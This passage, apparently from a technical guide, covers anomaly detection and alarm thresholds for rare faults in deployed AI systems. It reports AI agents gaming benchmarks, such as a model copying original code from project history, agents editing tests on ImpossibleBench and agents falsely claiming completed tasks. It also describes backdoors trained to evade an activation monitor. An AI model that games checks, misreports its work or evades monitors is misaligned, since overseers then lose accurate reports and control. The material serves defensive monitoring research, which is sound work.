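H is the average surprise, −log p, over the training data. The threshold is set by repeatedly drawing batches of M examples from normal data kept out of training and scoring each batch. The test caught several of the foreign image sets that plain likelihood had missed, though results varied greatly between models. It cannot catch foreign data with a normal level of surprise.

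Suppose normal replies have an average surprise of 0.6 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A reply stuck in a loop is easy to predict and might average 0.05. A detector that flags only low likelihood would rank it among the most normal replies, while the two-sided test would place it 5.5 standard deviations below the average.

#### What researchers have concluded since

The geometric explanation is disputed. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes some work that attributes the problem to errors in the models' density estimates, and other work that attributes it to low-level features, such as local texture, that are similar across datasets and outweigh the content. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites a more basic objection by Le Lan and Dinh, that even a perfect model can fail because density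 depends on how the analyst represents the data.

When outputs are ranked by probability density, the scale of measurement can change which one looks more unusual. Suppose the density of reply lengths is five times as high at 100 tokens as at 1,000 tokens, so the longer reply looks more unusual. If the analyst records the logarithm of the length instead, each density is multiplied by the length. The 1,000-token reply then has twice the density of the 100-token reply, and the shorter one looks more unusual. Embeddings have the same problem, but token probabilities avoid it because tokens are discrete.

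Most remedies adjust the likelihood. Some subtract a measure of how simple the input is, such as its size after compression, and others compare several models. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) uses similarity in meaning, measured by a pretrained network. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that the usual corrections still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers, so it keeps the likelihoods from every part of the model.

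For monitoring a deployment, the most useful remedy may be a likelihood ratio:

log p_live(x) − log p_reference(x)

The live system and a trusted copy of the same model should give a reply almost the same probability. When Anthropic's faulty servers gave high probability to Thai characters in English answers, the live system's probabilities alone might have looked normal, but a trusted copy would have given those characters a very low probability. Comparing the two requires running the model a second time on each reply checked.

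The problem also seems to be much less common outside raw images. Kim and colleagues tested normalizing flows, networks that compute an exact density by turning data into simple noise through reversible steps. On 47 tabular datasets, likelihood had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods, at 0.86. On nine of ten sets of image and text embeddings, it beat six other neural detectors. Kim and colleagues attribute this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features.

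But their claim that the failure is rare depends partly on a lenient definition. Likelihood counts as failing only if most of the 13 other methods score higher, and each of those does so by a set margin. A single method that is only slightly better is enough to stop a result from counting as a failure, and there is often one. On one dataset, likelihood ranked anomalies as more normal than normal data, but this did not count because the smallest gap was 0.0002. The average scores are better evidence, and on text embeddings they were modest, from 0.50 for film reviews to 0.76 for news.

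### Learning what safe text looks like

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, tried to detect harmful text by learning only from safe text. They collected about 40,000 safe prompts and ran each through three embedding models. Around each safe text, they drew a ball just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour among the other safe texts. They then computed four features for each new text:

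- whether it falls inside any safe text's ball
- how many of those balls it falls inside
- what share of the safe texts fall inside a ball around the new text, which reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other texts in the test
- whether that ball contains any safe text at all

Three embedding models give 12 numbers per text. A one-class support vector machine or a mixture of normal distributions, fitted to the numbers for safe texts, turns each text's 12 numbers into one anomaly score.

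The study covers 18 benchmarks of toxic language, hate speech, jailbreaks, harmful text in several languages and safe requests that sound risky. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, it reports a false positive rate of 2.0% at 95% recall, against 75.2% for what it calls the best baseline, and states this as a 37-fold improvement. But its results include better baselines, such as Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, at 51.7% and PolyGuard, a safety model, at 53.2%. The improvement over Perspective API is about 26-fold.

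The percentages may also not measure what Ganguly and colleagues say they do, which is the share of safe texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. On OR-Bench, a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, one version of the detector had a rate of 22.17%. That matches 133 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500. In a test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the rate was 4.35%, which matches 2 out of 46, but no whole number out of 250. The figures are therefore probably the share of harmful texts missed when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. Comparisons between detectors would still hold, but a 5% false positive rate would mean 500,000 false alarms in 10 million transactions.

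#### Different sources or different content

The safe test texts for OffensEval were mostly instructions written for AI assistants, while the offensive ones came from social media. A detector could separate them well just by recognising social media posts. To rule this out, the test would need harmless posts from the same source. The results were weaker when the safe and harmful texts had more in common:

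| Test | Safe texts | Harmful texts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Mostly instructions to assistants | Social media posts | 0.99 |
| OR-Bench | Safe prompts that sound risky | Harmful prompts from the same benchmark | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| HH-RLHF | Replies that human raters preferred | Replies that they rejected | About 0.5 |

On HH-RLHF, every detector performed at about chance level. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the preferred replies also contain profanity and a pair may differ by a single word. HH-RLHF is therefore an unusually hard test, but a reply with a wrong dose or an invented source can also differ from a correct one by only a word. OR-Bench is probably the fairest guide of the three to finding harmful requests in one traffic stream, and the detector did well on it. It was much weaker on XSTest, another set of harmful prompts, with an AUROC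 of 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard, a small safety model.

Two of the four features depend on the other texts in the test, which is a more serious problem for detecting rare faults. Offensive posts lie close to one another, so the balls around them are small and contain few safe texts. One fault among a million ordinary replies would have no such neighbours. Its ball would have to extend to ordinary replies and would probably include safe texts, which would make the fault look normal. When Ganguly and colleagues removed these two features, the reported error rates on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%.

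The reported rate on OffensEval also depended on the embedding model. It was 28% to 41% with larger models, instead of about 2%. The study shows that neighbour features can separate some harmful text from safe text without harmful examples, but not that they can find a one-in-a-million fault in a single product's replies.

The detector is fast enough for live use. Checking replies about every 20 tokens slowed text generation by 1.5% for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The detector reached a high AUROC on most benchmarks with about 500 safe examples, so a small team could at least test it on its own traffic.

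### Scoring the model's internal activations

Text embeddings show what an output says, while internal activations can show that the model is processing an input in an unusual way. The detector by Min and colleagues, called Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints, measures how much the activations change from one layer to the next at the last token of the prompt. For each layer, it computes

s = √( Σ [(δⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ]² )

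Here δⱼ is the change in the j-th activation, and μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that change over 200 clean examples. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations, because 200 examples are far too few to estimate the correlations among thousands of activations. The detector then converts each layer's s to a z-score and uses shrinkage to compute a full Mahalanobis distance across the 28 to 48 layers. An anomaly spread over several layers can stand out even if no single layer looks extreme.

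The threshold is the score that 10% of clean examples exceed when each is scored by a version of the detector fitted to the other 199. In the jailbreak tests, the detector caught 92% to 100% of prompts that told the model to play an unrestricted character. It caught 66% to 99% of prompts with a computer-optimised string of characters, depending on the model. It also caught every ordinary text instruction that an attacker had hidden in an email or a coding question. Malicious code hidden in a coding question was harder to detect, probably because code looks normal there, and the detector caught only 43% of it on Llama-3.

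Running the detector added less than 0.1% to the computation. The 200 examples have to come from the same kind of traffic as the inputs being checked, since a baseline of general instructions did not work for emails or coding questions. An attacker who knows the method can train a backdoor to keep the score low. In the strongest such test, the detector missed 77% of the triggered inputs for one type of backdoor, but only 17% and 4% for two others.

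The detector's main limitation for rare outputs is that it computes its score before the model writes anything, so a prompt gets the same score whether sampling then produces a good reply or a one-in-a-million bad one. It can find unusual inputs, including triggers nobody knew about, but it cannot identify bad replies to ordinary inputs.

### Unusual does not mean harmful

All these detectors measure distance from the baseline, but the analyst wants to find harm. Critics of the outlier approach can point out that an output's distance from the baseline often doesn't match how harmful it is. A sonnet about tax law or a conversation in a rare dialect is unusual but harmless. If 10 million transactions contain 10 serious faults and 10,000 harmless oddities with similar scores, a reviewer would read about 1,000 flagged outputs for each fault found.

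Harmful text that looks ordinary is a worse problem, because reviewing only the most unusual outputs won't find it. When Ganguly and colleagues applied a plain nearest-neighbour score to harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, the AUROC was 0.22, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Many harmful requests are simple questions in plain language, while some safe requests are long and peculiar tasks.

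False answers can be similarly hard to detect. Min and colleagues tested their score on 817 questions about common misconceptions, and its AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones was between 0.48 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it fluently and with high probability, so its reply may look just like a correct one.

The objection rules out using an anomaly score as a measure of harm. It doesn't rule out using one to search for faults that have no grader yet. Known failures can have their own graders, which look for a specific fault whether or not the output is unusual. Results from two of the studies suggest that the methods complement each other:

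- Xiao and Fan asked Mistral-7B, a small language model, to score how abnormal each text was. On one set of film reviews, it reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the best embedding detector. Averaged over all 12 datasets, the embedding detector was well ahead, at 0.81 to 0.56. A stronger language model might narrow that gap.
- Min and colleagues compared their score with a detector trained on labelled attacks. For plainly worded harmful requests to Llama-3, the labelled detector had an AUROC of 0.99 and the outlier score 0.65. The labelled detector needed examples of each kind of attack and 65 to 113 runs of the model per prompt.

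Flagging an output when either score is high is better than averaging the two. An ordinary-looking reply with clear evidence of an invented search would get a high grader score and a low anomaly score, and the average might hide it. Ganguly and colleagues also propose combining a low-compute outlier check for text far from the baseline with a reasoning model for cases near the boundary. Once a reviewer finds a new kind of fault among the outliers, the team can write a grader for it, so that detecting it no longer depends on its being unusual.

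A score for unusualness is better at finding harmful outputs when it compares features whose disagreement suggests a fault. For example, an output that cites 11 sources after the model opened 4 pages is more suspicious than a strange poem, even if the poem's embedding is farther from the baseline.

Some faults will still escape both methods. Suppose there are 100 serious faults, of which 70 belong to types with a grader and 30 do not, and half of each group look unusual. If graders catch 90% of the faults in the first group and the outlier score catches 80% of the unusual-looking faults in both groups, the two methods together find about 78. Of the 22 they miss, 15 look ordinary and belong to types without a grader, so neither method could have found them. Random review is unlikely to help, because a sample of 1,000 from 10 million transactions has only about a 0.15% chance of including any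 of those 15. User complaints or evidence from outside the conversation may be the only way to discover them.

### Matching a detector to the fault

The data needs below are rough starting points, except where the table names a study.

| Method | Rare outputs it suits | Data needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust z-score | Extreme length or repetition | A few hundred values per group | Almost none |
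| Mahalanobis distance | Odd combinations of a few features | Several times as many examples as features, or shrinkage | Very low |
| Isolation forest | Extreme values in a table of mixed features | A few hundred to a few thousand examples | Low |
| Nearest neighbour | Unfamiliar subjects or styles | Thousands of stored embeddings | An embedding and a search per output |
| Local outlier factor | Small departures from a tightly packed group | Thousands of stored embeddings, with enough in each group | Somewhat more than nearest neighbour |
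| One-class support vector machine | Text outside the normal range of subjects | Thousands of embeddings | Slow to train on a large baseline |
| Autoencoder | Broken patterns across many features | Tens of thousands of examples | Training a network, then one quick run per output |
| Two-sided likelihood | Loops and garbled text | Log-probabilities from normal replies | Almost none if already logged |
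| Likelihood ratio | Faults in the software or hardware that runs the model | A trusted copy of the model | A second run of the model |
| Neighbour features (Ganguly and colleagues) | Text unlike known safe text | At least 500 safe examples; the main tests used about 40,000 | Three embedding models; 1.5% to 6% slower in tests |
| Layer changes (Min and colleagues) | Backdoor triggers, jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 200 clean examples from the same kind of traffic, and access to activations | Under 0.1% extra computation |
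| Grader | Known faults, including ones that look ordinary | A written rule and labelled cases to check it | A language model call per output |

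## Set an alarm threshold when failures are one in a million

An anomaly score ranks outputs, but an analyst has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. When one output in a million is faulty, the number of alarms depends almost entirely on how often the detector flags the other 999,999.

### How rare faults swamp an accurate detector

A detector with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would flag, on average, 9.5 of the 10 faults in a set of 10 million outputs. It would also flag about 200,000 normal outputs, so a reviewer would read about 21,000 alarms for each fault found.

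Bayes' theorem gives the precision for any recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence π:

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

When faults are rare, the ratio of true alarms to false ones is close to rπ/f, where r is recall, π is the fraction of outputs that are faulty, and f is the false positive rate. If 10 million outputs contain 10 faults, a detector with 95% recall catches 9.5 of them on average. A false positive rate of one in 100,000 then gives about 100 false alarms and a precision of about 9%. For half of alarms to be real, the false positive rate must be just under one in a million, and for 90% to be real, it must be about one in 9.5 million. Better recall makes little difference, because even perfect recall would catch only half a fault more on average, while cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 1% would remove about 100,000 false alarms.

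*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the same problem in computer security. Its example is a small network that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The AI faults in our example are 20 times rarer than those intrusion records. Axelsson also cites research on control rooms in power stations and factories suggesting that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

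Tests of AI monitors usually involve failures much more common than one in a million. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for rogue agents, a language model judge had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. Because 8.1% of the agents' runs were rogue, 60% of its alarms were real. If one run in a million were rogue, only about one alarm in 59,000 would be real. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless interactions raise an alarm. The 1% limit would allow about 20,000 false alarms in the running example's 2 million conversations.

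Much lower alarm rates are possible. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand's account of a 2026 disclosure, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of task records from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, which is at most about 5 in 100,000, and many of those came from deliberate tests by staff. None reached the highest severity level. But a monitor also needs to catch real failures, and a low alarm rate doesn't measure whether it does.

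### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it also loses faults. Suppose the scores of normal and faulty outputs follow two normal distributions with the same spread. A detector with 95% recall at a 2% false positive rate then has an AUROC of 0.996, which looks nearly perfect. Moving its threshold gives:

| False positive rate | False alarms in 10 million | Recall | Precision | Precision if recall stayed at 95% |
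|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200,000 | 95% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 73% | 0.07% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 29% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 15% | 13% | 49% |

AUROC doesn't show this because it averages recall over every false positive rate from 0 to 100%. Rates below one in a million take up only a millionth of the curve's horizontal axis, so raising recall there from zero to perfect adds at most 0.000001 to the area.

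Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, simulated two detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.9 and used the same rule to limit false alarms. In batches of 1,000 outputs with 50 anomalies, the first detector found 49.5% of the anomalies and the second found 0.02%. The first gave some anomalies extremely high scores and others ordinary ones, while the second gave most anomalies moderately high scores. At a false positive rate of one in a million, the simulation's formulas imply a recall of 22% for the first detector and about 0.001% for the second.

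*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of computer-aided cancer detection, makes a similar point about medical screening. It adds that the area under the precision–recall curve, a common alternative to AUROC, also doesn't show the burden of false alarms by itself. Recall and the number of false alarms at the threshold the team will use are more useful. But to show that the false positive rate is below one in a million, a team needs 3 million normal outputs without a false alarm, by the rule of three.

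### Turning scores into p-values

A raw score of 7.3 doesn't tell an analyst how often normal outputs score that high. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, answer this by ranking the new score among n scores from a baseline that the detector did not train on:

p = (1 + number of baseline scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 baseline outputs score at least as high as a new output, the new output's p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. A new normal output is equally likely to rank anywhere among the baseline outputs, so the chance that its p-value is 0.005 or less is at most 0.5%. This holds for any detector and any distribution of scores, as long as new normal outputs come from the same distribution as the baseline.

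With n baseline scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). If n is 999, even the strangest output gets a p-value of 0.001, and so would about 10,000 of every 10 million normal outputs.

#### Limiting the share of false alarms

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged outputs that are normal. To keep it below a chosen level α, analysts often use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all m outputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k outputs with the lowest p-values.

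If an analyst flags every output with a p-value up to t, about mt normal outputs will be among them. When k outputs are flagged in total, the false share is about mt/k, and keeping it at or below α gives the limit t ≤ αk/m. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate when all the p-values share one baseline, which makes them dependent.

To flag 10 faults among 10 million outputs with a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is

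0.1 × 10 / 10,000,000 = 0.0000001, or 10⁻⁷

With n baseline scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so reaching 10⁻⁷ takes about 10 million baseline scores. Dividing the traffic into smaller batches doesn't help, because a batch of 1 million with one fault has the same limit, 0.1 × 1 / 1,000,000 = 10⁻⁷.

With a smaller baseline, the procedure fails abruptly. With 1 million baseline scores, the lowest p-value is about one in a million, and the procedure flags outputs with that p-value only if there are at least 100 of them. Typically there would be about 20, ten faults and about ten normal outputs, so even a perfect detector would flag nothing except about once in 5,000 attempts. Hennhöfer and Preisach show the same effect on a smaller scale. With 1,000 baseline scores and 1,000 new outputs, a perfect detector always finds the anomalies if there are ten, but only 3.1% of the time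 if there are five.

Even 10 million scores may not be enough, because a baseline of 10 million ordinary transactions would contain about ten instances of the fault. Those instances would score higher than many of the new faults and push the new faults' p-values above the limit. A reviewer would first have to find and remove the faults in the baseline without also removing strange but normal outputs.

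The guarantee also holds only on average over the baselines a team might have collected. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations with 1,000 baseline scores, the false discovery rate exceeded its 10% target for 31% of baselines. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that protects against an unlucky baseline with a chosen confidence. At 90% confidence, one version has a minimum of about 4.6/n with n baseline scores, so the example would need 46 million of them. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulation, the stricter p-value cut the share of anomalies found from 56% to 0.1%.

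These requirements apply when most alarms need to be real. A team that can check many false alarms needs much less data. For example, a team that wants to flag one normal output in 1,000 could set the threshold from 100,000 baseline scores, and the actual rate would be within about 20% of the target.

#### When the baseline drifts

If normal traffic changes after the team collects the baseline, the p-values are no longer accurate, and the relative error is largest in the tail. Suppose normally distributed scores rise by half a standard deviation because a new feature makes replies longer. A threshold meant to flag 5% of normal outputs would then flag 2.5 times as many, but one meant to flag one in 10 million would flag 13 times as many. If the scores fall instead, the detector misses more faults, and the team could mistake the lack of alarms for a lack of faults.

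Analysts can check for drift without labelled faults. If the outputs haven't drifted, about 1% of new ones should have a p-value of 0.01 or less, so a count of 130,000 in 10 million, instead of 100,000, would be a clear warning. A count near 100,000 is weaker evidence that nothing has drifted, because the far tail can change while the top 1% stays the same size.

Weighting can partly correct the baseline. If coding questions are now twice as common as before, each coding output in the baseline counts twice. But a new output's own weight limits how small its p-value can be, so a kind of output that has become ten times as common needs a baseline about ten times as large to reach the same minimum. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that weighting cannot add kinds of normal output that the baseline never contained. Estimating the weights also adds error, and the usual proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg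 procedure no longer applies. After the model changes, collecting a new baseline is usually safer than reweighting the old one.

### Setting a threshold beyond the data

Few teams have 10 million clean baseline scores for each product and language. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, get round the 1/(n + 1) limit by fitting a curve to the highest scores and extending it. Their algorithm, called SPOT, starts with about 1,000 values and sets a preliminary threshold t that 98% of them fall below. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, the tail curve used for reply lengths earlier, to the amounts by which the rest exceed t. The alarm threshold for a chosen probability q is then

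z = t + (σ/ξ) × [(qn/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

Here n is the number of values so far, N is the number above t, and σ and ξ are the scale and shape of the fitted tail. The algorithm handles each new value in one of three ways:

- A value above z raises an alarm and does not affect the fit.
- A value between t and z joins the tail data, and the algorithm fits the curve again.
- A value below t only adds to the count n.

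The method is fast. On a 2017 laptop, it could process more than 1,000 values a second, or 10 million in under three hours.

Its weakness, shared by all extrapolation from a fitted tail, is that an error in ξ can move the threshold a long way. In the earlier example, 1% of replies were longer than 2,000 tokens and σ was 500. An alarm set for one reply in a million would go off at 4,100 tokens if ξ is −0.2, at 6,600 if ξ is 0, and at 15,300 if ξ is 0.2. A baseline of 10,000 replies has only 100 in the tail, so if the estimate of ξ is 0, the margin of error is about 0.2 either way and all three values remain plausible. If the analyst assumes ξ is 0 and it is really 0.2, about 540 replies in 10 million would exceed the threshold instead of 10. With a million baseline replies, the margin of error shrinks to 0.02 and the threshold lies between about 6,200 and 7,100 tokens.

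*Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that setting the preliminary threshold t too high leaves too few values for a stable fit, while setting it too low mixes ordinary values into the tail. Siffer and colleagues designed the method for a single measure whose distribution has one peak. Reply lengths from a mixture of chat, coding and translation may have several peaks, so each use would need its own threshold.

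For data that drift, a version called DSPOT subtracts a moving average of recent normal values before applying the same steps. In a test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, its upper threshold stayed too high after the pattern changed, because the fit still included the old peaks. Siffer and colleagues suggest keeping only the most recent peaks, but this leaves fewer values for the fit.

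In a test on network attacks, SPOT caught 86% of the malicious traffic with a false positive rate below 4%, although q was one in 10,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because q applies to 50-millisecond windows and the false positive rate to the individual connections within them. Still, an analyst should not assume that q will equal the share of normal outputs that reviewers see. The test used values of q only down to about 8 in a million, so it provides no direct evidence about thresholds at one in a million or lower.

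### Reviewing in stages

A precision of one in 21,000 is impractical if people read every alarm, but it may be acceptable if a program does. At $2 per human review, checking 200,000 alarms would cost $400,000, or about $42,000 per fault found. At a tenth of a cent per automated check, it would cost $200, or about $21 per fault. The usual design therefore runs a cheap score on every output, runs a more expensive grader on the outputs that score flags, and sends those the grader also flags to human reviewers.

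Suppose the grader has 90% recall and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the normal outputs it receives:

| Stage | Outputs examined | Normal outputs passed on | Faults passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap score | 10 million | 200,000 | 9.5 |
| Grader | 200,010 | 200 | 8.6 |
| Human reviewer | 209 | 0 | 8.6 |

The human reviewer, assumed here to make no mistakes, finds about one fault in every 24 outputs they check. At two minutes per check, the checks needed for all 10 million outputs take about seven hours.

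The calculation multiplies the two stages' recalls and their false positive rates, which is correct only if the stages make mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two differently worded prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, so together they act as one slow detector. If the same odd but harmless replies mislead both the first-stage score and the grader, and the grader forwards 10% of them, the human reviewer gets 20,000 outputs instead of 209. The grader should therefore use different evidence. For example, it could check a claimed web search against the tool log instead of judging the reply's wording again.

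First stages that use little compute can work well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that said they had completed a task when they had not. With the same amount of human review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model judge. But this result may not carry over to very rare faults, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples and false claims made up 3% to 48% of failures in one of the two test environments.

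A first stage can also discard faults that the next stage would have caught. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, used a probe to classify the clear cases, so any harmful prompt that the probe scored as clearly harmless never reached the language model.

*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured this loss for web attacks. A fast model called Jev, working alone, caught 99% of attacks that try to reach files outside a permitted folder, a kind missing from its training data. When a simpler model trained on other attacks chose which 20% of traffic Jev would see, the two together caught only 19%. When a rule-based anomaly score that needed no attack data replaced the simpler model, the combination caught 97%. This is good evidence for using an outlier score to look for unfamiliar faults. But the same combination caught only 29% of attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them a score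 of zero, the same score they gave most harmless requests.

Based on the study's figures, running Jev on 10 million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. If Jev sent just one in 1,000 harmless requests to the next stage, that stage would cost more than Jev if each review cost more than about 3 cents. Human review costs far more than that, so a team can usually afford a better first stage if it saves even a small share of the reviewers' time.

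### Estimating how many faults the detector missed

Reviewing alarms reveals a detector's precision but not its recall. Checking a random sample of unflagged outputs can uncover missed faults, but when faults are one in a million, a sample of ordinary size provides very little information about how many the detector missed.

Suppose reviewers find five faults among the 200,000 alarms, and another five are hidden in the 9.8 million unflagged outputs. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs has only a 0.5% chance of including any of the five. If the sample contains no faults, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2,940 missed faults, so recall could be anywhere from 0.2% to 100%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the team would have to check 4.4 million outputs. A small random sample would still expose a gross failure, such as a detector that misses a fault affecting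 one reply in 1,000.

#### Sampling more where faults are likely

A team can learn more from the same number of checks by using importance sampling, which samples high-scoring outputs more often and corrects for it. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Pinterest, which estimates every day what share of views goes to rule-breaking content. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. Each selected item gets a weight of one divided by its selection probability, so oversampling risky items does not inflate the estimate. A small constant added to the risk score gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection.

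In a year of daily use, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations per item checked as sampling by views alone. In a simulation where 0.5% of items broke the rules, selecting items in proportion to their risk score narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the margin 2.9 times wider than using the score itself, because a few violations with low scores carried very large weights.

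In the running example, suppose four of the five missed faults are among the 98,000 unflagged outputs with the highest scores. The team checks 9,000 of those and 1,000 of the 9.7 million lower-scoring outputs. Its chance of finding at least one missed fault rises from 0.5% to 32%. Each fault found in the high-scoring group counts as 98,000/9,000, or about 11 faults, while each one found in the lower-scoring group counts as about 9,700. The estimate is correct on average, but a single find in the lower-scoring group could make it far too high.

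If the team finds no faults, it can rule out more than about 33 missed faults in the high-scoring group, but it can't rule out 29,000 in the rest. Because the team has moved 90% of its checks to the high-scoring group, its upper limit on faults that look ordinary is ten times higher than a simple random sample would give. Keeping a larger share of the checks for low-scoring outputs lowers that limit, but the team then finds fewer faults near the threshold.

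#### Mistakes by the grader

When a language model does the checking, its own false positives can swamp the estimate. If it has recall r and false positive rate f, the measured prevalence is

measured = r × true + f × (1 − true)

Dobi and colleagues point out that when 0.1% of items break a rule and f is also 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. With the same f, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged outputs would contain about ten apparent faults. This would suggest 9,800 missed faults when the actual number is five.

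Solving the equation for the true prevalence gives a standard correction:

true = (measured − f) / (r − f)

This works for fairly common violations but not for one-in-a-million faults. If a team estimates f from ten mistakes on 10,000 normal outputs, the 95% interval is about 0.05% to 0.18%, more than a thousand times as wide as the prevalence the team wants to measure. A person therefore has to confirm each apparent miss.

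#### Using a second source

User complaints can give a better estimate of recall than random sampling, because they come from people who have already found a fault. Suppose users report five faults, and the detector had flagged four of them. Its estimated recall is 80%. If it flagged eight faults in all, the estimated total number of faults is 8/0.8, or 10. Five complaints are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 28% to 99%.

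OpenAI has made such a comparison. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. If there had been 20 such reports, the result would put recall above 86% with 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that employees notice. Recall is probably lower for other kinds, because conspicuous faults are easier for both people and detectors to find.

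## Compare groups and periods to find small clusters

A fault that repeats can be harder to find with an anomaly score than one that happens once. Suppose a coding agent makes 10,000 tool calls, and in 200 of them it looks up the answer to its task instead of working it out. A nearest-neighbour detector that uses the same 10,000 calls as its baseline will find a close match for each of the 200, so they all look normal. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because the detector flags harmless one-off calls first, since they lie farther from their neighbours.

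The 200 calls stand out when the analyst compares groups. If other agents working on the same tasks rarely make such calls, the difference in frequency is obvious even though no single call looks odd. The groups can be model versions, tasks, servers or weeks, and the analyst looks for whatever is more common in one group than in the others.

### Mapping what one group does more often

Zhong and colleagues built their monitoring tool, Hodoscope, around this comparison. It works in five steps:

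1. A language model summarises each tool call without project-specific names.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. An algorithm called t-SNE places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. Hodoscope temporarily duplicates points from smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
4. The software estimates how densely each group's calls fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups. Areas where a group has an excess appear in red.
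5. The software picks calls from the group one at a time for a person to read.

In symbols, the fourth step computes, at each point p of the map,

Δ(p) = density of this group at p − average density of the other groups at p

The fifth step starts where the excess is largest. After that, it picks the call with the highest value of

w(Δ) × distance to the nearest call already picked

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the group's excess grows. The distance keeps the reviewer from reading one near-copy after another. Hodoscope does not label anything as misbehaviour, so the reviewer must decide whether an unusual habit is a fault or just a different way of working.

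#### What the comparison found

Commit0 is a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite the code removed from a software project. Its designers had left earlier versions of the code in the project's history. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models, the map for MiniMax-M2.5 showed a cluster of commands that searched this history, from which the agent was copying the original code. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

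Four other models each lost about 12.5 points. All the published scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved tasks to three, and the others each lost two. A loss of two tasks could be partly chance, so the evidence of cheating is much stronger for MiniMax-M2.5.

To measure how much reading the tool saves, the researchers counted how many calls a reviewer would see before the first confirmed fault. They used Commit0 and two other tests. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks with no honest solution, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests. The third test was a run of the SWE-bench coding benchmark in which a model called iQuest-Coder could look up future corrections in the project history. The table gives averages over ten runs, each on a random half of the data:

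| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With older, weaker models for summaries and embeddings | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope needed 6 to 23 times fewer calls than random review. But on Commit0 and SWE-bench, picking calls from the densest parts of the faulty group's own map worked almost as well as comparing groups. The evidence that the comparison helps comes mainly from ImpossibleBench, where results without it varied widely, averaging 62 with a standard deviation of 72. The two groups in that test were impossible tasks and ordinary ones, so the researchers already had a split that separated cheating from honest work. The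 ranks also count only calls from the group with the fault, so a reviewer who didn't know which of 15 models to suspect would have to read the top few calls for each.

HDBSCAN did worse even though the researchers used the correct answers to choose its settings. They fitted it to the other groups and looked for calls outside those groups' clusters. This method finds one-off oddities as well as repeated behaviours, whereas Hodoscope favours places where one group is dense and the others are sparse.

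#### From 2% to one in a million

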